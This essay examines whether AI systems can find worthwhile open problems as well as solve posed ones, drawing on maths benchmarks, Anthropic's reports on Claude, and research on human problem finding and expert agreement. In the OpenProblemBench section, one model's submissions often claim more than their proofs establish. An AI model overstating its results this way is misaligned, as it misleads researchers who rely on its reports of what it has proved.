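# Can AI systems find good open problems, or only solve the ones they are given?

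## Posed problems and found problems

Research involves both finding problems and solving them, and so far AI systems are known for solving them. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 mathematical questions that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been answered. For 55 of them, the solution materials credit an AI system with the key mathematics. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, after giving about 4,000 problems to one unreleased model. In both cases the questions existed before the models started work on them.

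Anthropic describes a similar pattern in its own research with its Claude models. According to *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 account of how much AI contributes to building AI, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain when it has to choose the goal. That division of labour could reflect a limit of the systems, or it could reflect habit, because giving a machine a problem is the convenient way to use it and by far the easiest way to test it.

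Most of these systems are language models, neural networks that learn to predict what comes next in a large amount of text. Developers then train them further to carry out tasks. A research agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to search papers and to write and run code, then continuing from the results. Part of the further training uses verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check such as a test suite or a proof checker grades the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This requires many problems that come with checks. It is much harder to build an automatic check for whether a question is worth asking.

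### What counts as finding a problem

A posed problem is given to the solver already stated, often with a way to check the answer. Problem finding means noticing and formulating a problem that nobody supplied, and choosing it over other things one might do. Psychologists have studied this since Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi's work with art students. *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?* (Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues, 2021) describes problem finding as the first step of creative problem solving, though people may return to it because they often restate a problem after learning more about it.

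An open problem is a stated question whose answer nobody in the field knows. A question can be hard and new to the model without being open. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems that mathematicians had already solved, each in at most 12 pages. The best system solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without extra machinery around it, solved seven. It is difficult to establish whether a question is open. Yao and colleagues collected 12,151 records from problem lists, workshops and surveys, and left the status of 46% of them unassessed, largely because the sources didn't indicate whether the problem was still open.

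Open problems also differ in how well defined they are. SERC's *Well structured versus Ill structured problems* (2010), a guide for university teachers, calls a problem well structured if the right procedure yields a right answer, as in converting miles to kilometres, and ill structured if it has no single certain answer. Here "well-defined" is slightly broader and means that it is clear what would count as an answer, even if nobody has a procedure for getting one. The Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is well-defined and has been open since 1742. How a town should prepare for hotter summers is ill-defined, and much of the work is deciding what the question is.

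Several activities, including rewording problems and writing exercises, resemble problem finding but fall short of it. A model that translates the Goldbach conjecture into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, has done skilled work, but the problem is unchanged. The distinction is less clear when a new wording changes what would count as an answer. Exercises are meant to train or test a solver, so their answers can already be known.

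Choosing the next step within a task takes judgement, so it is easy to mistake for problem finding. Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' working sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons; by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview won 64%. Anthropic points out that selecting moments where the researcher went wrong favours the models. On 127 other moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20%. In every session, a person had already decided what to investigate, so the test measures how well a model steers an investigation, not whether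 it can find one worth starting.

### How much people supply

Many cases fall between giving a system an exam question and leaving it to find its own problem. It helps to sort them by the amount given, meaning how much people supplied before the system began.

| Amount given | Everyday example | Scientific example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and scoring rule | Cut the heating bill by a fifth without letting any room fall below 19 °C | Construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which a program will check |
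| Problem only | Find out why the back bedroom is always cold | Explain why a drug that works in mice fails in people |
| Topic only | Do something about the heating | Find a question worth studying about how bacteria resist antibiotics |
| Field only | Make the house better to live in | Decide what a new microbiology laboratory should study |

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one of order 668 was an unsolved problem, but a computer can check a candidate almost instantly. The problem is from the *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, in which every problem has its own checking program. Epoch AI, the research group behind the collection, tracks AI progress. It provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI in August 2026, after an Anthropic researcher credited a team of three people and Claude.

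Supplying a problem and a rule for scoring solutions takes a good deal of work. Epoch AI's main cost for the collection is paying mathematicians to formulate the problems and build the checkers. It has also had to remove problems, one because a solution would not have been publishable in its own right and another because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. So even people who choose problems for a living, and have time to think about it, sometimes pick ones that do not matter much.

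The scale leaves out what people contribute during the work, which can be just as important. When a team working with AI solved another problem in the collection, about the Mathieu group M23, one member said that nobody could clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI reasoning. Epoch AI now has a separate "human + AI" label for such cases.

*When AI builds itself* describes a similar ladder, based on the work that Anthropic's employees receive as they gain experience. At first they carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. Later they receive a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on, for example what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic thinks Claude no longer needs people to supply the method but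 still needs them to supply the goal.

The ladder mixes inventing a method with finding a problem, which the scale keeps apart. The export button and the slow network are both posed problems, and they differ in how much of the method the employee has to invent. Only the plan for next quarter involves finding a problem, and even then the team presumably already has a product and users, which makes it a case of "topic only". A system could therefore climb most of the ladder without finding a problem.

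The distinction between posed and found problems matters for interpreting Anthropic's figures on "open-ended" tasks. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, which lack a clear specification and where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer pointed Claude at the incident with little explanation. Claude isolated the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This was impressive troubleshooting, but the engineer already knew that the crashes were a problem.

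The same goes for what Anthropic calls its first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project end to end. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored on how much it recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, although the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so the project belongs in the top row of the table.

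### A test made of posed open problems

In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how much information comes with a well-posed open problem. They assembled 82 unresolved questions, 46 from mathematics and 36 from theoretical physics. They drew candidates from a system that organises material extracted from papers, then checked the literature to see whether each was still open. For each question, the solver received the background, the exact statement, the reasons it matters, the progress so far and the references. It then had up to 12 hours, with a computer but no internet access, to produce one submission.

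One of the 82 problems concerns networks in which every point has the same even number of links, *d*, and the number of ways to put an arrow on each link so that every point has as many arrows coming in as going out. Linus Pauling estimated the logarithm of that number, per point, as log C(*d*, *d*/2) − (*d*/2) log 2, where C(*d*, *d*/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the *d* links. The problem is to determine whether the error in this estimate approaches zero as *d* grows, however large the network is. GPT-6 Astra proved that it does, with an error of order at most (log *d* / *d*)^(1/3). Other models proved special cases or left a step unproved.

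The proof is a real contribution, but the model started from a question that people had already found. Earlier theorems had covered only networks that met extra structural conditions. Someone had seen that these conditions might be unnecessary and that removing them was the problem to pose.

Four other models or copies of the contestants judged each submission, since no answer key can exist.

The judges were GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, all of which also competed as solvers. They accepted 15, 13, 9 and 9 of Astra's 82 submissions, for a mean solve rate of 14.0%, the highest in the test. The six other models averaged between 2.4% and 7.0%. All four judges agreed on eight of Astra's solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI judge, was the most generous of the four to both OpenAI models and the harshest, or tied for harshest, on all the others, which could mean it was biased or was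 better at spotting gaps in proofs. No human experts have graded the submissions, and there is no human baseline, so the 14% is an estimate with a wide margin of error. Astra's lead is more certain because it held under every judge.

The rate also depends heavily on who picked the problems. With Qwen3.8-Max as judge, Astra solved eight of the 36 physics problems and one of the 46 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to problem selection, because the mathematics set is full of famous broad conjectures, such as Goldbach's, while many physics problems ask for an extension of a specific construction.

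Other recent tests support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected because he considered them significant and difficult. Astra solved two of them on a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. Further attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000 across all attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page lists 17 of the 68 as solved since August, with or without AI.

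Later in October, Yao and colleagues tried seven agents on 40 recently solved problems and ten open ones. The agents had three hours per problem and no access to the literature. Each solved between zero and seven of the 40, and none solved any of the ten. The results depended on effort as well as ability. Several agents gave up within minutes, and GPT-6.1-sol went from two solutions to seven when the experimenters kept telling it to continue. None of these rates measures whether a model could have come up with any of the problems itself.

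### Five abilities

Problem finding involves several abilities, which take different experiments to test. The evidence covers five: proposing research questions, posing mathematical problems, noticing anomalies (observations that conflict with expectations based on theory or background knowledge), recognising what is not known, and judging which problems are worth pursuing.

There are good reasons to expect an AI system's ability to solve posed problems to differ from its ability to find good ones. Abdulla and Cramond (2019), in *The Creative Problem Finding Hierarchy*, argue that kinds of problem finding differ in how well-defined the problem is and in how much they require producing ideas rather than evaluating them. Proposing questions is mainly production and judging them is evaluation, so a system that is good only at production increases the need for judgement. Anthropic already reports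 something like this among staff working with capable models, who now have far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue.

Mathematics is a special case because mathematicians can state a conjecture exactly and a computer can often check the proof. Success in mathematics may owe a lot to this checking, which a biologist choosing an experiment doesn't have. Noticing anomalies requires attention to data. A model could write many sensible questions from paper abstracts and still miss an impossible number in its own results.

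OpenProblemBench gives some evidence that a model can make progress on an open problem and still misreport how much of it remains open. Kimi-K3 had the largest share of partial results that the judges rated as breakthroughs, about 6%. Yet between 40% and 73% of its submissions, depending on the judge, claimed more than their arguments established, compared with at most 10% for Astra where the judges reached a verdict.

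## What makes an open problem good

Open problems are easy to produce, but few of them are good. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives the example of working out the 10^(10^10)th digit of pi. Nobody knows that digit or has a reason to want it. He compares the situation to a country short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean, because there are infinitely many possible problems but only a few are worth anyone's attention.

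Bad problems also do some harm, because they take up time. In Tao's toy formula for new ideas in general, progress depends on the number of good ideas multiplied by the pool's signal-to-noise ratio. If that ratio is the number of good ideas divided by the number of bad ones, a pool of 10 good and 10 bad ideas scores 10, while a pool of 20 good and 200 bad scores only 2. A system that doubled the supply of good problems could therefore still leave a field worse off if it also added many bad ones.

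Researchers have to judge for themselves which open problems are good, because no authority decides for them. In the Quanta Magazine interview *What Makes for ‘Good’ Mathematics?*, Tao recalls that as a student he imagined a council of greybeards handing out problems, and was shocked to learn there wasn't one. Most of what researchers look for comes under five criteria. A good open problem is really open, well posed, tractable, important or fruitful, and not obvious.

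### Really open

A problem is open only if no one in the field has the answer, and some problems listed as open have already been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, and their status changed only because someone rediscovered or checked the old solution.

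A question can also lack an answer. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger pointed out in *Why-Questions* (1966) that a why-question takes something for granted. Asking why a drug works better in the morning assumes that it does, and if it doesn't, there is no explanation to find.

In an earlier paper, *An Approach to Explanation* (1962), Bromberger distinguished two ways of being ignorant. Someone may believe that a question has a right answer but see a decisive objection to every answer they can think of. Or they may lack the concepts needed to formulate the right answer. A detective who finds that every suspect has an alibi is ignorant in the first way. A physicist who asked in 1850 why the sun shines was ignorant in the second, because nobody yet had the idea of nuclear fusion.

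### Well posed

The philosopher Thomas Nickles gave a useful account of what makes a problem well posed in *What Is a Problem That We May Solve It?* (1981). On his view, a problem consists of constraints on the solution and the demand to find something that satisfies them. For example, the problem of cutting a heating bill by a fifth without letting any room fall below 19 °C has two constraints, and a plan that leaves the bathroom at 15 °C breaks one of them. Nickles's account answers an old puzzle about how anyone can search for something they don't yet know, because the constraints describe the solution well enough for people to recognise it.

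Erdős sometimes left constraints out of his problems. Quanta Magazine reports that he stated some ambiguously, and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

However, a vague question can be more valuable than a precise one. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement of logic is valid. Nobody had yet defined a mechanical procedure, so anyone who rejected problems with missing constraints would have rejected this one. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each supplied a definition and proved that no such procedure exists, and Turing's definition became a foundation of computer science.

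Someone has to keep a question like that in mind before they can state it properly. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought this was normal in science. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he described seeing a problem as sensing that scattered facts are connected in a way nobody yet understands. Scientists can't fully put this sense into words, but it guides their search and lets them feel when they are getting closer.

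Polanyi and Nickles differ over how much of a problem people can write down, which matters for testing whether a model can find one. If a problem is a set of constraints, as Nickles holds, judges can assess a model's proposal by reading it. If Polanyi is right, a scientist and a model could write the same question when only the scientist has any sense of where it leads, and judges couldn't tell that from the text.

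### Tractable

A problem is tractable if somebody has a plausible way to attack it. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, considered a problem important only if it was tractable in this sense. In a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, he observed that nobody at Bell Labs had worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have brought a Nobel Prize and any amount of money. He did not consider these problems important because nobody had a way to attack them. This is sound advice for someone choosing what to work on next. For other purposes it is better to keep tractability and importance separate, because a new method can make a problem tractable without making the answer more valuable.

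In *How to Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), the biologist Uri Alon plots problems on separate axes for feasibility and interest. A researcher can cross out any problem if another is both easier and more interesting. Among the problems that remain, the more interesting ones are always harder, and the right choice depends on the person. Alon recommends easier problems for new graduate students than for experienced researchers. He wants researchers to judge interest for themselves, and suggests they ask which problem they would work on if they were the only person on Earth. Two scientists could therefore plot the same problems differently without either making a mistake.

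Feasibility has become hard to estimate in mathematics. Tao (2026) writes that AI tools have flattened the difficulty landscape in many areas, which has destroyed people's ability to locate promising new problems there. A problem teaches people most when it lies a little beyond what known techniques can do, and there is now no clear line between what AI can and can't solve. Tao blames how fast the technology changes and AI companies' refusal to disclose their failures. For its collection, Epoch AI asks for open problems that have resisted serious attempts by professional mathematicians. That resistance is good evidence that a problem is hard for people, but weaker evidence of how hard it will be for an AI model next month.

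### Important or fruitful

A problem is important if the answer matters, and fruitful if work on it leads to other results. The remote digit of pi is a bad problem mainly because it is neither. It is also far out of reach, but the first digit beyond the longest computation so far is open, well posed and within reach of anyone with enough computing power, and finding it would be just as worthless.

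A problem can be fruitful even if its answer is not important in itself, and Fermat's Last Theorem is an example. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2, and little of interest follows directly from it. Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote in 1816 that it didn't much interest him, since he could easily come up with many such statements that nobody could prove or refute. But he underestimated what people would develop while trying to prove it. Ernst Kummer's work on it and related questions in the 1840s helped to create algebraic number theory. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in the 1990s, and mathematicians have since used his methods to settle other questions.

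A problem's importance also changes as its field develops, as the philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). In his account, a problem becomes more important when a successful theory turns it into a model case, or when it proves to be more general than competing problems. It becomes less important if people decide that the supposed effect wasn't real or belongs to another field.

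Laudan thought the importance of unsolved problems was especially hard to judge, because it may be unclear which field should explain them. Nineteenth-century scientists couldn't agree whether Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, belonged to biology, chemistry or some branch of physics. It later provided some of the best evidence for atoms. Someone choosing a problem is therefore guessing how important it is, which only later work will establish.

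### Not obvious

A proposal is an obvious follow-up if many competent readers of the same paper would also make it. If a trial tested a drug only on men, for example, the obvious follow-up is to test it on women. That may also be the most valuable next step, so being obvious doesn't make a problem bad. But whoever proposes it deserves less credit, because someone else would soon have proposed it too.

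Original problems are also very easy to invent. If you square your phone number and ask for the digit of pi at that position, you will probably be the first person to ask that question. Originality counts in a problem's favour only if the problem does well on the other criteria.

AI may be making it riskier to work on a problem that others can easily identify. Tao says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort that solves the problem before the original project has reached its potential. He worries that researchers will respond by keeping promising directions to themselves.

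### What an attempt is worth

Tao thinks open problems in pure mathematics matter mostly because people's efforts to solve them develop the field, as happened with Fermat's Last Theorem. Tao's *Math 2.0* (October 2026) calls problem solving only a proxy for more valuable long-term goals.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) argues that human work on a hard problem used to advance many goals together, including developing theories, understanding the world and training the next generation. Somebody would invent a technique, a community would form around it, students would learn it, and the resulting theory might turn out to apply elsewhere. Mathematicians could pursue solutions and trust that this would advance the other goals too.

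When AI solves a problem, Tao (2026) wrote in September, it is "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed, and new targets located". The loss of new targets bears most directly on problem finding, because if people find new problems largely by working on old ones, machines that solve the old ones could shrink the supply. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that people who lack crucial understanding of a subject can't work out what they need to know. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists that the push by AI companies to solve problems as a benchmark is harming mathematics.

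A simple formula makes it easier to see what the argument depends on:

V = p·a + s − c

The value of an attempt at a problem is V = pa + s − c, where p is the chance of solving it, a is the worth of the answer, s is the worth of the by-products and c is the cost. Suppose an answer is worth 2, and people and a machine each attempt the problem. The people have a 10% chance of solving it, and their attempt produces by-products worth 5 and costs 3, so its value is 0.1 × 2 + 5 − 3 = 2.2. The machine has a 90% chance, produces no by-products and costs 0.1, so the value of its attempt is 0.9 × 2 + 0 − 0.1 = 1.7. The human attempt is worth more, even though it will probably not solve the problem.

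Small changes can reverse this result. If the answer were worth 3 instead of 2, the machine would come out ahead. Tao's argument is therefore much weaker for a problem like how to treat a disease, where people want the answer itself.

The machine is also thirty times cheaper, so for the cost of one human attempt it could try thirty such problems, with a total value of 51. Tao could answer that nobody has thirty such problems to spare. He describes identifying a promising problem as the scarce resource. If he is right, the comparison should be per problem rather than per unit of cost.

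The most doubtful number is the zero for the machine's by-products. If they were worth just 0.5, a tenth of what the human attempt yields, the machine would match the human. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, writes that the AI systems he has worked with already produce beautiful new ideas and do far more than quickly carry out arguments a strong researcher would already understand.

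People can also learn from a machine's proof afterwards, though some proofs make this difficult. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He published a four-page announcement and a 17-million-line archive of Lean code (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). Few people will learn much number theory by reading that archive, so somebody will have to extract the ideas, perhaps with AI's help. *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving new and compelling explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs have traditionally earned. In terms of the formula, that would reward people for producing s.

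AI may eventually find new problems as well. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year, predicted in July that AI would be proposing new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Etingof and Gerovitch expect in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that mathematicians will still have to formulate and prioritise questions, but they accept that AI may eventually do this better too. If it does, finding good problems will no longer depend on people struggling with old ones.

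### Stand-ins for "good"

Researchers who test or train AI systems to find problems can't measure most of the five criteria directly, so they use stand-ins. They ask experts which proposals they prefer, count citations, check whether later papers took up the same idea, or try the proposal and look at the results. Tao objects to counting solutions by citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The same objection can be raised against all four stand-ins.

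Trying the proposal seems the most reliable of these, but it can mislead when a good idea takes a long time to show results. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery* gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of planets on circular orbits around the sun was the better theory but made worse predictions. A correct idea can take decades or longer to pass such checks, and few tests of AI systems can run that long.

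| Stand-in | What researchers do | Criterion it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert preference | Ask experts which proposals they would rather see pursued | Really open, because an expert may not know about an old solution. Often tractable as well, since nobody has tried the idea yet |
| Citations | Count how many later papers cite the work | Tractable, because failed attempts often leave no paper to cite |
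| Match with later papers | Check whether other researchers went on to do what the system proposed | Not obvious, because a match means that somebody else had the same idea |
| Results of trying it | Carry out the project and see what it yields | Important or fruitful, when the benefits take longer to appear than the test lasts |

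## How people find problems, and how well this has been measured

The best-known experiment on problem finding took place in an art school. In the early 1960s Jacob Getzels, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, suspected that creative scientists stand out more for noticing new problems than for solving them well. His evidence was anecdotes from scientists' lives. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who was looking for a thesis topic, wanted to watch problem finding as it happened. He chose artists because an observer can follow a drawing from the blank sheet to the finished work, as he explains in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014), which reprints their 1971 paper.

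### The still-life experiment

The subjects were 31 men in their last two years at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. Each came alone to a studio where 27 objects lay on a table, including a bunch of grapes, a gear shift and a velvet hat. He arranged whichever objects he liked on a second table and drew, with no time limit, until he thought the drawing was finished. On the scale of how much people supply, this is "topic only", because he was told to make a still life but not what it should be about.

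Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi measured problem finding by what each student did before he started to draw. They counted the objects he touched, and scored how unusual his chosen objects were (the book was the most popular choice and the lens the least) and how closely he explored them. For exploration, a student earned 1 point for carrying objects straight to the second table, 2 for feeling their weight or texture, 3 for experimenting with them, such as by looking through the prism or folding the hat, and 5 for both feeling and experimenting. His total score, from 1 to 4, was 1 plus the number of these three measures on which he was above the group's median.

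Five artists and critics then rated the drawings for originality, craftsmanship and overall value, without knowing who had made them. The problem-finding score had a correlation of 0.54 with originality (Abdulla, 2016, *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding and Creativity*). This is a strong result for psychology, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. But it is imprecise because there were only 31 students, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.75. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi found no such relationship between problem finding and craftsmanship.

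Some students seemed to know from the first strokes what the drawing would be. Others changed it as they went along, and Csikszentmihalyi recalls that experts preferred these students' work. One student in this second group chose to draw grapes because he had spent his summers at his uncle's vineyard, then decided on each stroke by looking at the one before.

Part of the correlation may come from overlap between the two measures, since the score rewards choosing rare objects and the judges rated originality. A student who chose the lens, which hardly anyone else used, would produce a drawing that looked different from the other 30 whether or not he had discovered anything. The experiment also doesn't show whether exploring the objects made the drawings more original, because students weren't randomly assigned to explore. More imaginative students may both explore more and make more original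 drawings.

The follow-ups are more impressive because they looked at careers. Sawyer recounts in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that the researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation. Those who had worked in a problem-finding way were far more successful as artists, and eight of the 11 who had worked this way least had left art altogether. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi presented this work in their 1976 book *The Creative Vision*.

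After 18 years the results were less clear. Some of the most promising students from the wider research project were working in real estate or remodelling old houses, and one was a plumbing contractor. Women at the school had scored higher than men on the creativity tests and had better ratings from their teachers, but none of them was now a professionally known artist, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that nobody can explain creative success by studying individuals alone, because other people decide whose work gets attention. Career success, like citations, is therefore a poor measure of how well someone finds problems.

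Attempts to repeat the drawing study have given mixed results. Abdulla describes a 1976 study by Bouchard and Drauden that used a similar method and found a negative relationship between formulating problems and solving them. A study of young writers supported the original finding, but it compared only eight creative students with eight less creative ones. A study of students composing melodies found no significant effect.

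### What later tests asked people to do

*Problem Finding and Creativity*, a 2018 meta-analysis by Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, combined 40 studies with 6,649 participants, from children to adults. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32), so people's scores on one account for about 5% of the differences in their scores on the other. The correlation is close to the one another meta-analysis found between creative achievement and divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas.

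The correlations behind this average vary widely. Abdulla's earlier version of the analysis lists 196 of them, ranging from −0.50 to 0.99, and attributes almost 99% of the variation to real differences between studies rather than chance. The 0.99 comes from a single study with a very large sample, and without it the average falls to 0.196. Two distinct abilities would rarely correlate so strongly, so the two scores in that study probably measured much the same thing. Another study supplied 40 of the correlations. The analysis counted each one separately, although results from the same people are not independent, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow.

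The relationship was weaker in science and mathematics (0.16) than in writing (0.36). It was also stronger in children (0.30) than in adults (0.21), which makes these figures harder to apply to professional researchers.

Most of the tests had little to do with research. In a typical one, Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues asked 90 sixth graders to come up with as many problems as possible involving friends or schoolmates, including imaginary ones. In other tests, people restate a social dilemma in several ways. In another, they solve a series of visual puzzles and then invent a new one. Abdulla and Cramond found at least 13 terms for problem finding across 199 articles, and few of the articles tried to distinguish between them.

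The listing test has a serious flaw. Its scorers count a child's ideas, the different categories those ideas fall into, and the ideas that are rare in the group. Among the sixth graders, the number of problems and the originality score correlated at 0.96 or higher, so the originality score added almost no information beyond the length of the list. A language model would score very well on such a test just by writing more.

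The children also had no reason to choose between their problems, because they weren't told to evaluate any. Choosing is the most important part of finding a problem when a laboratory can afford only one project. Many of the creativity tests in these studies also involve writing long lists (of uses for a spoon, for example), so some of the average correlation of 0.22 may reflect a general willingness to keep writing.

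### What working scientists choose

Few studies have tested accomplished scientists. Abdulla describes one from 1994, in which Rostan gave tasks to 80 men, some artists and some scientists. Half had won critical acclaim, and the rest were competent professionals. The acclaimed men spent a larger share of their time finding the problem. But the correlations from this study ranged from −0.11 to 0.65, depending on what Rostan compared, and a psychologist had still set the tasks.

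Scientists' own accounts of their work are a richer source, but they suffer from hindsight. Csikszentmihalyi and his students interviewed 91 eminent people, including 12 Nobel laureates. If most of them remembered following a hunch that colleagues thought was foolish, we would learn little unless we also knew how many forgotten scientists had done the same. Kevin Dunbar avoided this difficulty by observing laboratories during the work itself, but such studies are rare.

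Another approach is to infer what scientists choose to study from what they publish. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) did this for biomedical chemistry in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*. They used millions of abstracts to build a network that links two chemicals if a paper has connected them. The first paper to connect aspirin with a particular hormone adds a link, and is a risky choice because there may be nothing to find. Another paper about a known effect of aspirin repeats an existing link, which makes it a conservative choice.

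Conservative papers were much more common, and the mix of strategies changed little as chemical knowledge grew. Risky papers were more likely to have a high impact, but the extra reward was too small to make up for the risk of failure. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a safe project has a 90% chance of producing a paper with 10 citations, and a risky project has a 40% chance of producing one with 18. The risky paper would be cited more if it appeared, but the safe project has the higher expected number of citations, 9 compared with 7.2. Foster and colleagues also studied winners of major prizes, and think that occasional gambles on extraordinary success best explain why scientists take such risks.

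A research strategy that is sensible for an individual scientist can be bad for science as a whole. In *Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues estimated which strategy best explained the links between chemicals that appeared in 30 years of papers and patents. They treated a chemical as important if it already had many links, and a problem as difficult if it connected chemicals far apart in the network. They then simulated thousands of other strategies on part of the network to see how many experiments each would need to uncover the same knowledge.

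The scientists stayed close to chemicals already known to be important. This strategy works well in a young field and suits people who need to publish steadily. In a mature field it was far less efficient than the best alternatives, yet scientists became more conservative over time. Rzhetsky and colleagues concluded that taking more risks and publishing failed experiments would speed up discovery substantially.

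These findings make human choices a questionable standard for AI. If a model proposes the same projects that scientists go on to pursue, it may only have learned to be as cautious as they are. A model that doesn't need to publish regularly to keep a job could also do better than the field as a whole without having better judgement than any individual scientist.

The network is a crude picture of research, though. Some new links are trivial, while a second trial that only repeats an old link can reveal that a popular drug is dangerous. Published papers also leave out the problems that scientists rejected or tried without success, so we can't tell from them how well scientists choose problems.

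### How far experts agree

If neither careers nor publications are a reliable measure, we can ask experts which problems are good, but experts often disagree. In the art school, the agreement between individual judges on originality was only 0.31, where 1 would be perfect. One of the five judges equated originality with honesty and naivety.

Averaging several judges helps. If *r* is the agreement between single judges, the reliability of the average of *k* judges is

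R = *k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

With five judges and *r* = 0.31, this gives 1.55 / 2.24 = 0.69, the figure in the original paper. Reaching 0.9 would take about 20 judges. A single judge's ratings are so noisy that even a method that predicted the experts' shared opinion perfectly would correlate with them at only about 0.56 (the square root of 0.31). A model's correlation of 0.5 with a single expert could therefore be close to the highest possible.

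The best evidence on scientific experts' judgement comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran its reviewing, sent 10% of the submissions to two independent committees, which often disagreed. The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment, and estimated in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that about half of the accepted papers would change if the review were rerun. Choosing papers at random would change about three quarters of them, since the conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. The reviewers therefore did better than chance, but luck affected which borderline papers were accepted.

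Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, attributed about half of the variation in the 2014 scores to reviewers' subjective opinions. They also compared the scores with the citations the papers had received in the seven years since. Among accepted papers, scores had no correlation with citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced to later publications, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

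This helps in interpreting tests of AI proposals. Experts' approval of a model's idea is reasonable evidence that the idea is not nonsense, but much weaker evidence that it is among the best. The NeurIPS reviewers were also judging finished papers, with results. People judging a proposed problem have to guess the results, so they may well agree less often.

Weak agreement doesn't always mean someone is wrong. One expert may value a problem for its practical use and another for its theoretical interest. Cortes and Lawrence warn against trying to remove the subjective element from reviewing. A field may even benefit when people who disagree work on different problems, as long as somebody will fund them.

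### The same test for people and GPT-4

In an early direct comparison, *The Task Task* (Chu, Hu and Ullman, 2024) asked people and GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to design challenges for game show contestants. Members of the public recruited online rated GPT-4's challenges about as creative, original, fun and difficult as people's. GPT-4's challenges tended to be shorter, and they combined concepts that were further apart in meaning.

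By 2024 a language model could invent a problem, in the everyday sense of a task for someone else, about as well as ordinary people could. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and there is little reason to think that newer models would do worse. This is much weaker evidence about research, because a game-show challenge doesn't have to be open or important, and nobody needs to know whether working on it will lead anywhere. Combining distant concepts can also make a challenge entertaining without producing a useful research problem.

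The people in the study were not specialists in inventing challenges. Matching them is a real achievement for a machine, but it is little evidence of how close the machine is to matching specialists.

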